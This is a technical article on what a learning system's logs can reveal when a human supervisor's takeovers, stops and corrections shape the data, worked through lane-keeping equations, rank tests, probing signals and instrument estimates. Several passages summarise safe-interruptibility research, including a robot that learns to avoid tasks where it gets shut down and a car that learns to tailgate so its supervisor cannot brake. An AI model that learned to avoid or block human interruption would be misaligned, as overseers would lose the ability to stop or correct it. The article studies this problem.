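# Identifiability when a supervisor's corrections feed back into a learning system

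## How a supervisor's corrections enter the data

Many learning systems have a supervisor who can intervene. A safety driver brakes a self-driving car, an operator steers a robot arm back toward the object it missed, or an engineer in a chemical plant takes a valve off automatic control. The correction changes both what happens next and the data from which the system later learns. Those data may then fit several different accounts of the world or of the person who intervened, or strongly support a wrong one. Identifiability concerns which of those accounts could be distinguished with unlimited data of this kind.

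The learner is the system that learns, and the supervisor is the person or thing that can override, stop or correct it. The record is the log of states, actions, corrections and outcomes.

### The loop

In each turn of the loop, the learner proposes an action in the current state of the world, and the takeover rule determines whether the supervisor steps in. When the supervisor is human, this rule is usually unwritten. It describes when that person tends to intervene, and it may be partly random. If the supervisor stays out, the proposed action becomes the executed action. If the supervisor steps in, the executed action comes from the corrective policy (what the supervisor does after taking over) and may or may not differ from the proposal. The world then responds with a new state and perhaps a reward. Control engineers call this response the plant dynamics. The step is added to a log, and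 eventually a training procedure uses the log to update the learner. This changes both the learner's proposals and the situations in which the supervisor has reason to intervene.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, a study of robots that learn from human takeovers, put the first half of this loop into one formula. Write x for the current state, h for the recent history of states and actions, π for the learner's policy (its rule for choosing actions), g for the takeover rule and c for the corrective policy. The probability that the executed action is u is then

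P(u | h) = g(h)·c(u | h) + (1 − g(h))·π(u | x)

where g(h) is the probability of a takeover after history h. Suppose a learner proposes "left" at some junction 80% of the time, and the supervisor takes over on a quarter of visits and always goes right. The vehicle goes left on 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of visits.

The formula allows g to depend on history, and human takeovers do seem to depend on it. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks, logging about 200,000 steps in all, and scored the robot's actions against a separately trained reference policy. The current action scored about the same at takeovers as at other moments, but at takeovers, progress over the preceding steps had flattened or reversed. This result is evidence against the common modelling assumption that supervisors take over because of the action just proposed, although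 a simulator study with eight people is a weak basis for conclusions about supervisors in general.

Training procedures also differ in how they use corrections to update the system. Some treat the corrections as demonstrations to imitate, some penalize the behavior that preceded a takeover, and some store the corrected steps with all the others.

### Four kinds of correction

"Correction" covers interventions at different points of the loop, and they disturb different variables.

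| Correction | What the supervisor does | What changes at once | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Substitutes another action for the proposed one | The executed action | The next state, and the situations the learner meets after it |
| Stop | Halts the learner or moves it somewhere safe | The executed action and the length of the run | The outcome of the proposed action never appears |
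| Edit or label | Alters or annotates logged actions, rewards or examples | The record alone | The learner, at its next update |
| Retraining | Changes the learner's parameters or its objective | The learner's policy | Proposed actions, and through them all later data |

Overriding an action before it is taken and editing the logged action afterwards can leave identical lines in a log. The next state follows from the logged action after an override, but after an edit it follows from the original action, which the log no longer shows. A model fitted to the edited line will therefore attribute the result of one action to another. Deleting the corrected lines is not a safe alternative. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper on systems that learn from reward while a human can halt them, Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

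Retraining affects the data more than other corrections do. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats halting as one part of corrigibility, the larger problem of how to build an advanced system that allows its creators to correct what they see as mistakes in its construction. Once they retrain the system, the old record describes the proposals of a policy that no longer exists, and perhaps rewards under an objective that no longer applies.

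### What a record can determine

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the word "identifiability" in 1949. Manski (2022) recounts in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in which one knows the whole probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Any uncertainty that remains is an identification problem. Formally, let θ be a complete description of the world and the supervisor, P(θ) the distribution of records that θ implies, and q(θ) the quantity of interest. Then q is identifiable if q(θ) = q(θ′) whenever P(θ) = P(θ′).

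The junction is a small example of how this fails. Suppose the developers know their learner proposes "left" 80% of the time, but the log records only the executed actions, not who chose them, and 60% of those actions are "left". A supervisor who takes over on a quarter of visits and always goes right would produce that figure, but so would one who takes over on half of all visits and goes left on 40% of those, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Logging more visits would only confirm the 60%. Manski concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve such a problem, which requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. At the junction, that data could be as simple as a column marking takeovers.

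Even an identifiable quantity can be impractical to estimate when there is too little data. *What can be estimated?* (2019) defines a quantity as estimable if it is identifiable and small changes in the distribution of the data cause only small changes in the estimate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty with an application to language models, includes a parameter that choices between lotteries identify in principle. But at the study's sample sizes, with the number of choices matched, those lotteries narrowed the parameter's interval by about 0.8% and left its error unchanged.

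Bias is a separate problem, in which the data would support the right answer but the estimation method converges on a wrong one. Supervision invites bias because it creates a closed loop, where actions depend on earlier or current outcomes. (In an open loop, someone fixes the actions in advance or draws them at random, without looking at the results.) *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture by Enqvist from Linköping University, distinguishes two difficulties with closed-loop data. The action becomes correlated with past disturbances, so several methods that work in open loop give biased estimates, and the experiment may contain too little information to fix a unique model. Enqvist illustrates the bias with 10,000 samples from one simple loop. A model with the correct form for the world response but a simplified description of the noise misses the true response. A model that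 also describes the noise properly recovers it accurately from the same samples, so neither a shortage of data nor a lack of identifiability can explain the first model's error.

### Seeing an action and setting it

A confounder is an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. Human supervisors often introduce confounders because they act on things they see and hear that the system's sensors do not capture.

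For example, an operator might slow a delivery robot down when the floor looks wet. The floor is wet on half of all runs, but the log doesn't record whether it was wet on a given run. The operator slows the robot on 90% of wet runs and 10% of dry ones. On a wet floor, the robot falls on 40% of runs at full speed and 20% when slowed. On a dry floor, it falls on 4% at full speed and 2% when slowed. Slowing therefore halves the risk on either surface. Yet in the log, 18.2% of slowed runs end in a fall, compared with 7.6% of full-speed runs, because most of the slowed runs are on wet floors. A learner that fitted falls to speed would wrongly estimate that slowing the robot makes falls more likely.

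The notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where one sees action x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if one sets the action to x, which means replacing whatever mechanism normally chooses the action in the causal model with x and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. For the robot, P(fall | slow) is 18.2%, while P(fall | do(slow)) is the plain average over wet and dry floors, 11%. At full speed the two numbers are 7.6% and 22%.

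Careless estimation can go wrong here, but there is also an identification problem. The log of speeds and falls would be exactly the same in a world where the floor plays no part and slowing the robot really does raise the risk from 7.6% to 18.2%. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, observational data leave questions about the effects of interventions undetermined. Answering them requires outside knowledge, typically assumptions about which variables influence which. If the floor were the only hidden influence and the log recorded it, comparing runs on the same surface would be enough to show that slowing the robot halves the risk.

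### Three things a learner may try to learn

A learner may use the same record to estimate any of three things: the world response (which state follows which action), the value of actions (how much reward they lead to in the long run), or the supervisor's standards for judging behaviour and habits about when and how to step in. Success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. An outdoor job is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot does best by staying inside, which is the opposite of what its designers intended. The robot could predict rain, boxes and shutdowns without error and still learn these values, because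 they are correct for a task that includes the interruptions, even though nobody meant to set that task.

Learning the supervisor's habits too well can also do harm. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which delays both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate. It has learned a real pattern in Adam's behavior, but now Adam can't brake when he needs to. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore want agents to learn the dynamics of the environment without learning the pattern of interruptions. However, a learner trying to infer what Adam considers safe needs that pattern as its evidence.

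A supervisor's habits are easy to mistake for standards. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections often differed from what the fully trained robot did, although both succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time. The researchers attributed this to different ways of doing the same job, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who steers the arm to the left may not object to a grasp from the right.

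### Origins, and a running example

Control engineers met the problem first, because they could seldom switch the controller off. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) note that engineers often have to leave it on for safety or production reasons, and that in economic and biological systems the feedback may be part of what is being studied. They credit several earlier authors, including Akaike, with pointing out that in a loop driven only by noise, standard correlation methods can return the inverse of the feedback law instead of the process. They also show that other methods give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases, and that feedback need not make the estimates less accurate. In *Closed-loop identification*, MacGregor and Fogal (1995) show that a human operator's interventions during a supposedly open-loop experiment have an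 effect equivalent to feedback under certain conditions.

A second line of work starts with Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, which introduced the idea that a controller must both steer a system and find out how it behaves. The controller finds this out through what Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, called trial actions. Much later, in AI safety research, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked whether a learner would come to resist or seek out interruptions. Their interruption scheme consists of a function that indicates when to interrupt, a probability that the interruption takes effect, and a policy that acts while it lasts. The function and the probability together form a takeover rule, and the policy is a corrective policy.

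Two equations hold enough of the problem to work with:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

u(t) = −K·x(t) + r(t)

Let x(t) be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane at time t. If nobody steers, a is the share of that distance that carries over to the next moment, and b is how far one unit of steering moves the vehicle. The disturbance w(t) covers gusts, bumps and everything else outside the model. The executed action is u(t). For simplicity, the supervisor is in charge at every step, so the second equation is the corrective policy, where K is how hard the supervisor steers back per unit of distance from the centre and r(t) is any additional steering. When r(t) is a known variation, independent of the disturbances and added to reveal the effect of steering, it is called a probing signal. The world response consists of a and b but not K, which describes the supervisor.

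Gustavsson and colleagues used almost the same pair of equations, without r, as a cautionary example. Recent papers still use this form. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, works with a many-variable version of the first equation and treats b as the central unknown, since nobody can study the effect of an input without using it. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) keeps the known controller, the noise and the added signal r, and models the unknown system with a neural network. In the lane example, the data are a log of x and u. However long the log is, whether it determines a and b separately depends heavily on what r contains.

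## Checking whether the record can reveal how the world responds

Suppose that in the lane example a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, and that the supervisor always steers back with K = 1 and adds nothing, so r = 0. Because a is greater than 1, the vehicle would drift further from the centre at every step if nobody steered. Substituting the steering rule into the equation for the vehicle gives

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − bK·x(t) + w(t) = (a − bK)·x(t) + w(t)

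Here a − bK = 0.6, so on average each step removes 40% of the deviation. A long enough log is sufficient to estimate the 0.6 to any desired accuracy, but not a and b separately, because they affect the data only through this combination. The steering column adds no information, since u = −x in every row. A world with a = 0.6 and b = 0, where the vehicle returns to the centre by itself and steering has no effect, would generate the same logs with the same probabilities. So would a = 1.6 and b = 1, or any other pair with a − b = 0.6.

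The difference appears when the supervisor leaves. Ignoring noise, a deviation of 1 then grows to about 6.7 in 20 steps (1.1^20), while the model with a = 0.6 and b = 0 predicts that it shrinks to about 0.00004. Developers who relied on that model would wrongly conclude that the vehicle no longer needed supervision, and they could not detect the error from the model's fit to the log.

Knowing K does not help either. In the cautionary example from Gustavsson and colleagues, moving b by any amount γ and a by γK leaves the fit unchanged. The equally good models therefore form a line, and K gives its slope but not the position of the true model on it. The same is true with many states and actions. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) state in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that data collected under fixed linear feedback depend on the world response only through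 the closed loop, so models that share a closed loop are indistinguishable.

When several systems fit the record, estimation software will usually still return one of them, and Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) note in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* that it often gives no sign that there are others. In the lane example, least squares with a very small penalty on large coefficients would choose the pair nearest to zero, a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, which gives a model where steering left moves the vehicle right.

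Neural networks have the same difficulty. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, 2026) proposes a method that allows only models that the controller used during data collection would stabilize. In experiments, it outperformed direct methods when excitation was weak and feedback had correlated the inputs with the noise. But the stability requirement alone would not rule out any of the rival models in the lane example, because they all give 0.6 under the supervisor's control.

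### The rank condition

A matrix test detects the problem. If the state consists of n numbers and the action of m numbers, the matrix has n + m rows, and each column lists a logged state with the action taken at that moment underneath. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a linear system without noise, the data uniquely determine how the world responds if and only if this matrix has rank n + m, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

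In the lane example n = m = 1, so the rank must be 2. Without noise, three steps under K = 1 give

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| u | −1 | −0.6 | −0.36 |

The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. If the supervisor had steered by −0.216 at the third step instead of −0.36, the rank would have been 2. The next deviation would have been 0.288, and two equations would have given a and b exactly. With noise, an accurate estimate requires more than a single unusual correction, but it still requires rows that are not all multiples of one another.

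Persistent excitation means that the data vary enough to reveal every unknown parameter. In the noise-free linear case, that is the rank condition above. Engineers also use the term for a property of the input sequence alone, which they can check before an experiment. A sequence is persistently exciting of order k if writing it in k rows, each shifted by one step, gives linearly independent rows. The constant input 1, 1, 1 fails at order 2 because the shifted row is the same as the original, while 1, 1, −1 passes. Van Waarde and colleagues explain that, by a result of Willems and co-authors, an input that is persistently exciting of order n + 1 guarantees the rank condition if the system is noise-free and controllable (meaning that suitable inputs can bring it to any state).

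That guarantee does not carry over to a supervised vehicle in gusty wind, where checking that the actions vary is not enough. The gusts keep the steering wheel moving, so the sequence of steering actions passes the shifted-row test at every order. But the matrix of states and actions still has rank 1, because the wheel never moves independently of the vehicle's position.

A record can still be useful after a rank failure. Van Waarde and colleagues call data informative about a property if every system consistent with the data has that property. In their two-state example, two recorded steps leave two coefficients completely free, but every remaining system is controllable. In the lane example, every remaining model is stable under K = 1, but only some are stable without a supervisor.

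### A second gain

If the supervisor steers more gently for a while, with K = 0.6, the log from that period gives a − 0.6b = 0.8. Subtracting the earlier period's equation, a − b = 0.6, leaves 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.1. Each gain restricts the pair (a, b) to a line, and lines with different slopes cross at one point. Pelckmans (2010) derives the same pair of equations for a first-order system in *System Identification, Lecture 8* and shows that the solution is unique exactly when the two gains differ.

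The estimate of b is more accurate when the two gains are further apart. Suppose the estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 are each off by 0.01, in opposite directions. With gains of 1 and 0.6, the error in b is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. With gains of 1 and 0.95, errors of the same size would put b off by 0.4, which is nearly as large as its true value.

Larger systems may need more than two gains. Gustavsson and colleagues show that without any added signal, the number of different feedback rules must be at least 1 + (number of inputs)/(number of outputs). A system with as many inputs as outputs therefore needs only two suitably chosen rules, but one with two inputs and one measured output needs three. Each rule must be in force for a non-zero share of the time. They add that finding several controllers with acceptable performance may be easier than keeping performance acceptable while injecting an extra signal.

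Takeovers can provide this variation without a planned experiment. If the learner steers with a gain of 0.6 and the supervisor with a gain of 1, a record that includes both contains two feedback rules. However, the calculation assumes that the world responds the same way under both. Suppose the supervisor takes over on rough roads, where a is 1.2, and the learner drives on smooth ones, where a is 1.1. The two periods then give 0.7 and 0.8, and solving the equations as before produces b = 0.25 and a = 0.95. The road surface is a confounder, and the estimated vehicle is stable without steering although the real one is unstable on both surfaces.

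### A probing signal

The supervisor, or a device attached to the steering, can also add a probing signal r(t) in the form of small nudges. The vehicle then follows

x(t+1) = (a − bK)·x(t) + b·r(t) + w(t)

Because r varies independently of everything else on the right-hand side, a regression of the next position on x and r estimates b as the coefficient on r. Adding bK to the coefficient on x then gives a. This works even when K never changes. Gustavsson and colleagues prove more generally that if there are as many independent added signals as inputs, and those signals are rich enough, the system is identifiable under any of the linear feedback rules they consider.

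*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how rich the signal has to be for a common family of linear models. The formula uses the number of past outputs, inputs and disturbances in the model, the complexity of the controller and any delay to find an order of persistent excitation that is always sufficient. For the lane example, this is order 2, which a random sequence of equal left and right nudges satisfies.

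Estimating b precisely from small nudges requires a long record. The standard error of b is roughly the standard deviation of the gusts divided by the product of the standard deviation of the nudges and the square root of the number of steps. If the nudges are a tenth as large as the gusts, an estimate of b = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1 after 10,000 steps. Reducing that to 0.01 takes either a million steps or nudges as large as the gusts over the same 10,000 steps. Choosing the probing signal is therefore a separate design problem.

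### Delays, nonlinear corrections and prior knowledge

The structure of the loop sometimes separates a from b without a change of gain or an added signal. Suppose the supervisor reacts one step late, so that u(t) = −K·x(t−1). Then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − bK·x(t−1) + w(t)

The coefficient on the current position now reflects a, and the coefficient on the previous position reflects the effect of steering. With K = 1, the regression coefficients are 1.1 and −0.5, which give a and b directly. Hu and colleagues prove that if the controller's order or delay is high enough relative to the order of the system, the data are informative without any probing. *Identification and the information matrix*, by Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, quantifies how a more complex controller reduces the external excitation that identification requires.

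With this remedy, the regression finds the right answer only if the modeller already knows that the vehicle's own motion depends on just one past position. A vehicle that does not respond to steering, and whose next position depends on its last two positions with coefficients 1.1 and −0.5, would produce the same log. Gustavsson and colleagues show that this limitation is general. When the feedback is linear, unchanging and noise-free, one can add terms to a model of the system that cancel around the loop, so no test of the data afterwards can establish the system's true order.

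Identification from nonlinear corrections depends on a similar assumption. Gustavsson and colleagues report an earlier result for noise-free, continuous-time linear systems with fixed feedback: the system is identifiable exactly when it is controllable and the control law is nonlinear in the states. Human supervision is often nonlinear. A safety driver might ignore small deviations and correct only large ones, so the gain is 0 near the center and higher further out. If the vehicle is linear, any change in its behavior between the two zones must come from the steering. But if the model allows the vehicle's own motion to be any function f(x), that function can account for the difference, and the data again don't determine b. Flexible models such as neural networks therefore lose much of the benefit of nonlinear feedback unless something else restricts them.

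Prior knowledge can also replace excitation. If engineers have measured b = 0.5 on a test track, they can use the supervised log to calculate a = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) states the general rule for noise-free data. When the effect of the inputs is known, the states must have full rank n, but there is no requirement on the actions.

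### When the record covers only part of the system

A record may also leave parts of the system unexplored. Ulusarslan and colleagues study which parts of a linear system a single experiment determines, given its starting state and inputs. They define the visible subspace as the smallest subspace that contains the starting state and every direct effect of the inputs, and that the state can't leave under the system's own dynamics. The experiment therefore can't move the state outside it. They prove that if the data vary enough within this subspace, all systems consistent with the experiment have the same dynamics there and the same input effects, even when the full system is not identifiable. The data don't constrain the dynamics outside the subspace, though prior knowledge may.

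Suppose the vehicle carries a hanging load that isn't swinging at the start, and that neither steering nor the vehicle's motion sets it swinging. The state has two dimensions, lane position and swing, but the experiment reaches only lane position. Without disturbances, a sufficiently varied record determines how the vehicle responds to steering, but not how strongly a swinging load would push the vehicle or whether a swing would grow or die away.

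The researchers tested the theorem on 270 simulated cases with ten-dimensional states, where each experiment reached between five and ten dimensions. Without observation noise, three standard identification methods recovered the dynamics on the visible subspace almost exactly, but their errors for the full system stayed well above zero. A fourth method, which fitted a linear differential equation by gradient descent, had larger errors and did not recover even the visible part exactly. The researchers suggest that practical training effects caused this. The starting state also mattered. In a separate test with systems that the inputs could not fully control, every case was fully identifiable when all entries of the starting state were kept, but only 27% were when each entry had a 25% chance of being kept rather than set to zero.

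The theorem has two limits that matter for supervised systems. First, it requires states and actions to vary independently within the visible subspace, so it doesn't apply to the original lane example, where the record covers the only state dimension but u is always −x. Second, the subspace shows which directions the record covers, but not how far it extends in each. In a linear system, small deviations from the centre are enough to predict the effects of large ones. But a real vehicle may skid once it turns sharply enough, and if the supervisor always prevents such turns, the theorem gives no reason to trust the model's predictions about them.

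### Losing information as control improves

Good control tends to make the data less informative. Pelckmans points out that control aims to keep deviations small with limited effort, while identification needs inputs with substantial energy. A supervisor or learner that settles on one good feedback rule also removes the variation that comes from changing rules.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, analyze the loss using Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with an unknown parameter. Let θ be a parameter that affects a and b, and write a′ and b′ for the rates at which they change with it. When the state is fully observed and there is no probing, the one-dimensional version of their formula for the average information per step is

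information = (a′ − b′K)² · Var(x) / Var(w)

This is zero whenever a′ = b′K, however noisy the system or long the record. In the lane example, raising a and b by the same amount θ gives a′ = b′ = 1, so K = 1 provides no information about θ. If the 0.6 is already known, K = 0.9 provides about 0.017 units of information per step, and K = 0.6 about 0.44. Estimating θ with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 5,800 steps at K = 0.9 and 225 at K = 0.6.

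Lee and colleagues show that near-optimal feedback can put a system in this position, including for parameters that matter for control. A learner that uses certainty equivalence (acting as if its current estimate were the truth) may then keep collecting data that can't correct the estimate. To fix this, they propose adding a probing term. In one of their numerical examples, a design parameter s affects what the sensor measures. For large s, the information about an unknown parameter was about 18.6/s² under the optimal controller alone, 20.4/s² with probing noise of size 1, 194/s² with size 10, and 17,600/s² with size 100. The information still fell towards zero at every noise level as s grew.

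An error that the data can't reveal may or may not worsen control. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) makes this distinction precise.

### A checklist for real records

The model is worth checking before any data are collected. Gevers and colleagues distinguish between the identifiability of a model structure and the informativeness of the data. If a model describes the effect of steering as the product of two unknown numbers, such as tyre grip and a linkage ratio, no amount of driving data will separate them. If the model is identifiable, three checks on the record cover most of the problems above.

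1. Compute the rank and condition number of the matrix of states and actions, after putting the variables on comparable scales. The condition number is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value. Noise and rounding can give a nearly useless matrix full rank, but its condition number will be very high. For models with memory, include the past states and actions that the model uses.
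2. Count the distinct supervisor behaviors, including the learner's own policy when it is in charge. Ten drivers who all steer with the same gain count as one. Check how long each behavior lasted, how much they differ, and whether road, load or weather changed along with them.
3. Predict the action from the state and measure the share of its variation left unexplained. Try a flexible prediction as well as a linear one. If only the linear prediction leaves something unexplained, identification rests on the assumption that the world is linear.

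The lane equations show how these measures change together. The table gives approximate values for four records, with b's standard error calculated for 10,000 steps.

| Record | Condition number | Steering not explained linearly by position | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, no nudges | Infinite | 0% | b not identifiable |
| K = 1, nudges a tenth the size of the gusts | 25 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
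| K alternating between 1 and 0.6 in long, equal blocks | 8 | 6% | 0.035 |
| K = 1, nudges as large as the gusts | 3 | 34% | 0.01 |

Variation in steering that position doesn't explain helps estimate b only if it is independent of the disturbances. A driver who feels a gust and steers against it produces such variation, but it depends on the gust and so biases the estimate.

The checklist also cannot confirm that the model has the right memory or that the world is linear. A better test is to predict what happens under a supervisor whose data were not used to fit the model. The model with a = 0.6 and b = 0 predicts that 60% of a deviation will remain after one step whatever the supervisor's gain, but with a gain of 0.6, 80% of the real vehicle's deviation remains.

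## Removing bias when corrections respond to disturbances

The bias that a driver introduces into ordinary regression by steering against gusts is easiest to calculate for a log with one row per second and a supervisor who reacts within the second. Let y be the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane, u the steering in the same row, and v the push from wind and bumps. To keep the algebra short, ignore any carry-over from earlier rows:

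y = b·u + v

u = r − K·y

As before, b is the effect of steering, K the supervisor's gain and r a probing signal. Each equation contains the other's left-hand side, so they have to be solved together:

u = (r − K·v)/(1 + bK)

y = (b·r + v)/(1 + bK)

A gust to the right therefore produces steering to the left in the same row. Regressing y on u gives the covariance of the two divided by the variance of u. Write σr² and σv² for the variances of r and v. The factor 1 + bK cancels, which leaves

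slope = (b·σr² − K·σv²)/(σr² + K²·σv²)

The table gives the result for b = 0.5, K = 1 and σv² = 1, with standard errors for 10,000 rows.

| Variance of the nudges, σr² | Regression slope | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.485 | 0.0015 |

Without probing, the slope is −1/K for any value of b. This is the inverse of the feedback law, an estimate that Gustavsson and colleagues warned about. The learner has mistaken the supervisor's behavior for the vehicle's response to steering, and would conclude that steering right moves the vehicle left. With probing, the slope is a weighted average of b and −1/K, where the weight on b is the share of the variance in steering that comes from the nudges. At σr² = 2 the two terms cancel, and steering appears to do nothing.

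The standard errors do not reflect this bias. At σr² = 1 the estimate is 100 standard errors from the true value, and a longer log would only narrow the interval around −0.25. Even when the nudges have a hundred times the variance of the gusts, the estimated slope is ten standard errors too low.

More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. Spectral analysis estimates the response separately at each frequency, and Enqvist's equations for the loop lead to the same kind of ratio at each one. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) includes a data set of 10,000 samples on which spectral analysis produces a peak near 1 radian per second, with low estimated uncertainty. The true system has no such peak, which comes from noise passing through the feedback.

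### Using the probing signal as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that moves the action, is independent of the disturbance, and affects the outcome only through the action. The probing signal r meets all these conditions. Instead of comparing y with u directly, one can compare how far each of them moves with r:

b = cov(y, r)/cov(u, r)

In the solved equations, one unit of r raises u by 1/(1 + bK) = 2/3 and y by b/(1 + bK) = 1/3. Dividing the increase in y by the increase in u gives 0.5, the correct value of b. The gusts don't bias this estimate because they are uncorrelated with r. The factor containing K cancels, so we can estimate b without knowing how the supervisor steers.

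The ratio is a less precise estimate than regression gives. Its standard error is about σv(1 + bK)/(σr√N) for N rows. With nudges a tenth as large as the gusts, 10,000 rows give a standard error of 0.15. Statisticians call nudges this small a weak instrument. Regression on the same rows would have a standard error of only 0.0015, but its estimate would be −0.985, which has the wrong sign.

r must also act only through u. Suppose the device that nudges the steering also drags slightly on one wheel, so that each unit of r moves the vehicle by a further 0.1 directly. The ratio becomes (0.5 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.67. Engineers could not detect this error from the log of y, u and r, so they have to rule out a direct effect from what they know about the device.

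### When ordinary regression is enough

The bias above depends on steering and position influencing each other within one row. Suppose instead that the log has finer steps, so that an action affects only later positions:

y(t) = b·u(t−1) + v(t)

u(t) = r(t) − K·y(t)

If the gusts are white noise, meaning that each one is independent of all earlier ones, then u(t−1), which the supervisor chose before v(t) arose, is independent of v(t). Regressing y(t) on u(t−1) now gives 0.5 in a long enough log. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, explain that in general, under suitable conditions, a model's prediction from past data is independent of the new noise even when there is feedback, so one can fit the model as if there were no feedback.

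According to Enqvist, this requires a delay in the loop, a stable closed loop, informative data, and a model flexible enough to describe both the world response and the noise. The lane example with a fixed K and no nudges meets every requirement except informative data.

Real gusts last longer than one step. Let e(t) be a fresh shock with variance 1, and suppose half of it still pushes the vehicle one step later, so that v(t) = e(t) + 0.5·e(t−1). The steering at t−1 responds to e(t−1), half of which is also part of v(t). With K = 1 and nudges of variance 1, the regression slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. Lasting gusts would not have biased this regression if nobody had been steering in response to the position.

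A noise model removes the bias. The analyst estimates the 0.5 in the gust equation together with b, usually by the prediction-error method, which chooses the parameters that make one-step forecasts as accurate as possible. At each step, the software estimates the last shock by comparing the last forecast with what happened. Before estimating the effect of steering, it subtracts the part of that shock that should still be present. If the noise model has the correct form, the estimate returns to 0.5.

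A delay doesn't prevent bias if the supervisor anticipates disturbances. A driver may see trees bending and steer before the gust arrives, so that u(t−1) depends on v(t). A noise model built from past data cannot remove this dependence, because the data recorded before the driver acts contain no trace of the gust. The gust is then a confounder, as it would be in a sequence model trained on the same log. The probing signal still works as an instrument, provided that its timing doesn't depend on the weather.

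By contrast, Anderson and Gevers report that direct fitting can handle corrections that depend on shocks that have already arrived, as well as on the measured outcome. The noise model must be minimum phase, which roughly means that an analyst can reconstruct past shocks from past data.

### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Control engineers divide the remedies into three families. Pelckmans notes that all three have the same identifiability conditions but can give different results on a particular data set.

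In the direct method, the analyst fits a model to u and y and ignores the feedback and r. The method requires no knowledge of the supervisor, whose behavior may be complicated or change over time. Anderson and Gevers had such cases in mind and give a manual operator as an example of unknown feedback. The method also works when the world response is unstable without control, as long as the closed loop and the model's one-step predictor are stable.

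The method's weakness is that errors in the noise model can bias the estimate. Enqvist gives a formula in which the squared bias at each frequency is the product of three factors: the noise relative to the total input, the share of the input that comes from feedback on the noise, and the squared error in the noise model. If any one of them is close to zero, so is the bias. An analyst who doesn't know the form of the noise can start with a very large model and simplify it afterwards. In Enqvist's example, a model with 50 coefficients on past outputs and 100 on past inputs came fairly close to the true first-order system, and reducing the model to first order made it more accurate.

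The indirect method starts from r and y and requires an exact description of the controller. The analyst first estimates how the closed loop responds to r. This is an open-loop problem, because r doesn't depend on the noise, and so the noise model can be wrong without biasing the result. In the one-row example the response is g = 1/3. The second step removes the effect of the controller:

b = g/(1 − gK) = (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5

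An error in K causes an error in the estimate of b, and strong control magnifies it. If the supervisor's true gain is 10, then g is 0.083. An analyst who believes the gain is 9 will calculate b = 0.33, and one who believes it is 11 will calculate b = 1. Enqvist adds that actuator limits also count as controller errors. For example, a steering wheel that cannot turn any further no longer follows u = r − K·y. The method is seldom a good choice for human supervisors, because nobody has written down their gain.

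Joint input-output methods treat u and y as outputs of one system driven by r and noise. The analyst estimates the response of each to r, then divides one by the other, as in the instrument calculation above. A variant, the two-stage method, avoids the division. The analyst predicts u from r, which keeps only the part of the steering that the nudges caused, and then regresses y on this predicted steering. As before, the noise model can be wrong and the controller unknown, but r must be in the log, and a poor model in the first stage spoils the second.

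Some joint methods don't need a measured r. They infer both the world response and the feedback from the combined statistics of u and y. Anderson and Gevers point out that this works only if the feedback is linear and constant over time, apart from added noise. These methods therefore can't be used for a driver who tires or changes habits, but the direct method can.

In the one-row example, the indirect method with the right K gives exactly the same number as the instrument on any data set, because u = r − K·y holds in every row. The instrument calculation uses the measured response of u, while the indirect method calculates that response from an assumed K. If the log contains u, there is little reason to rely on an assumed K.

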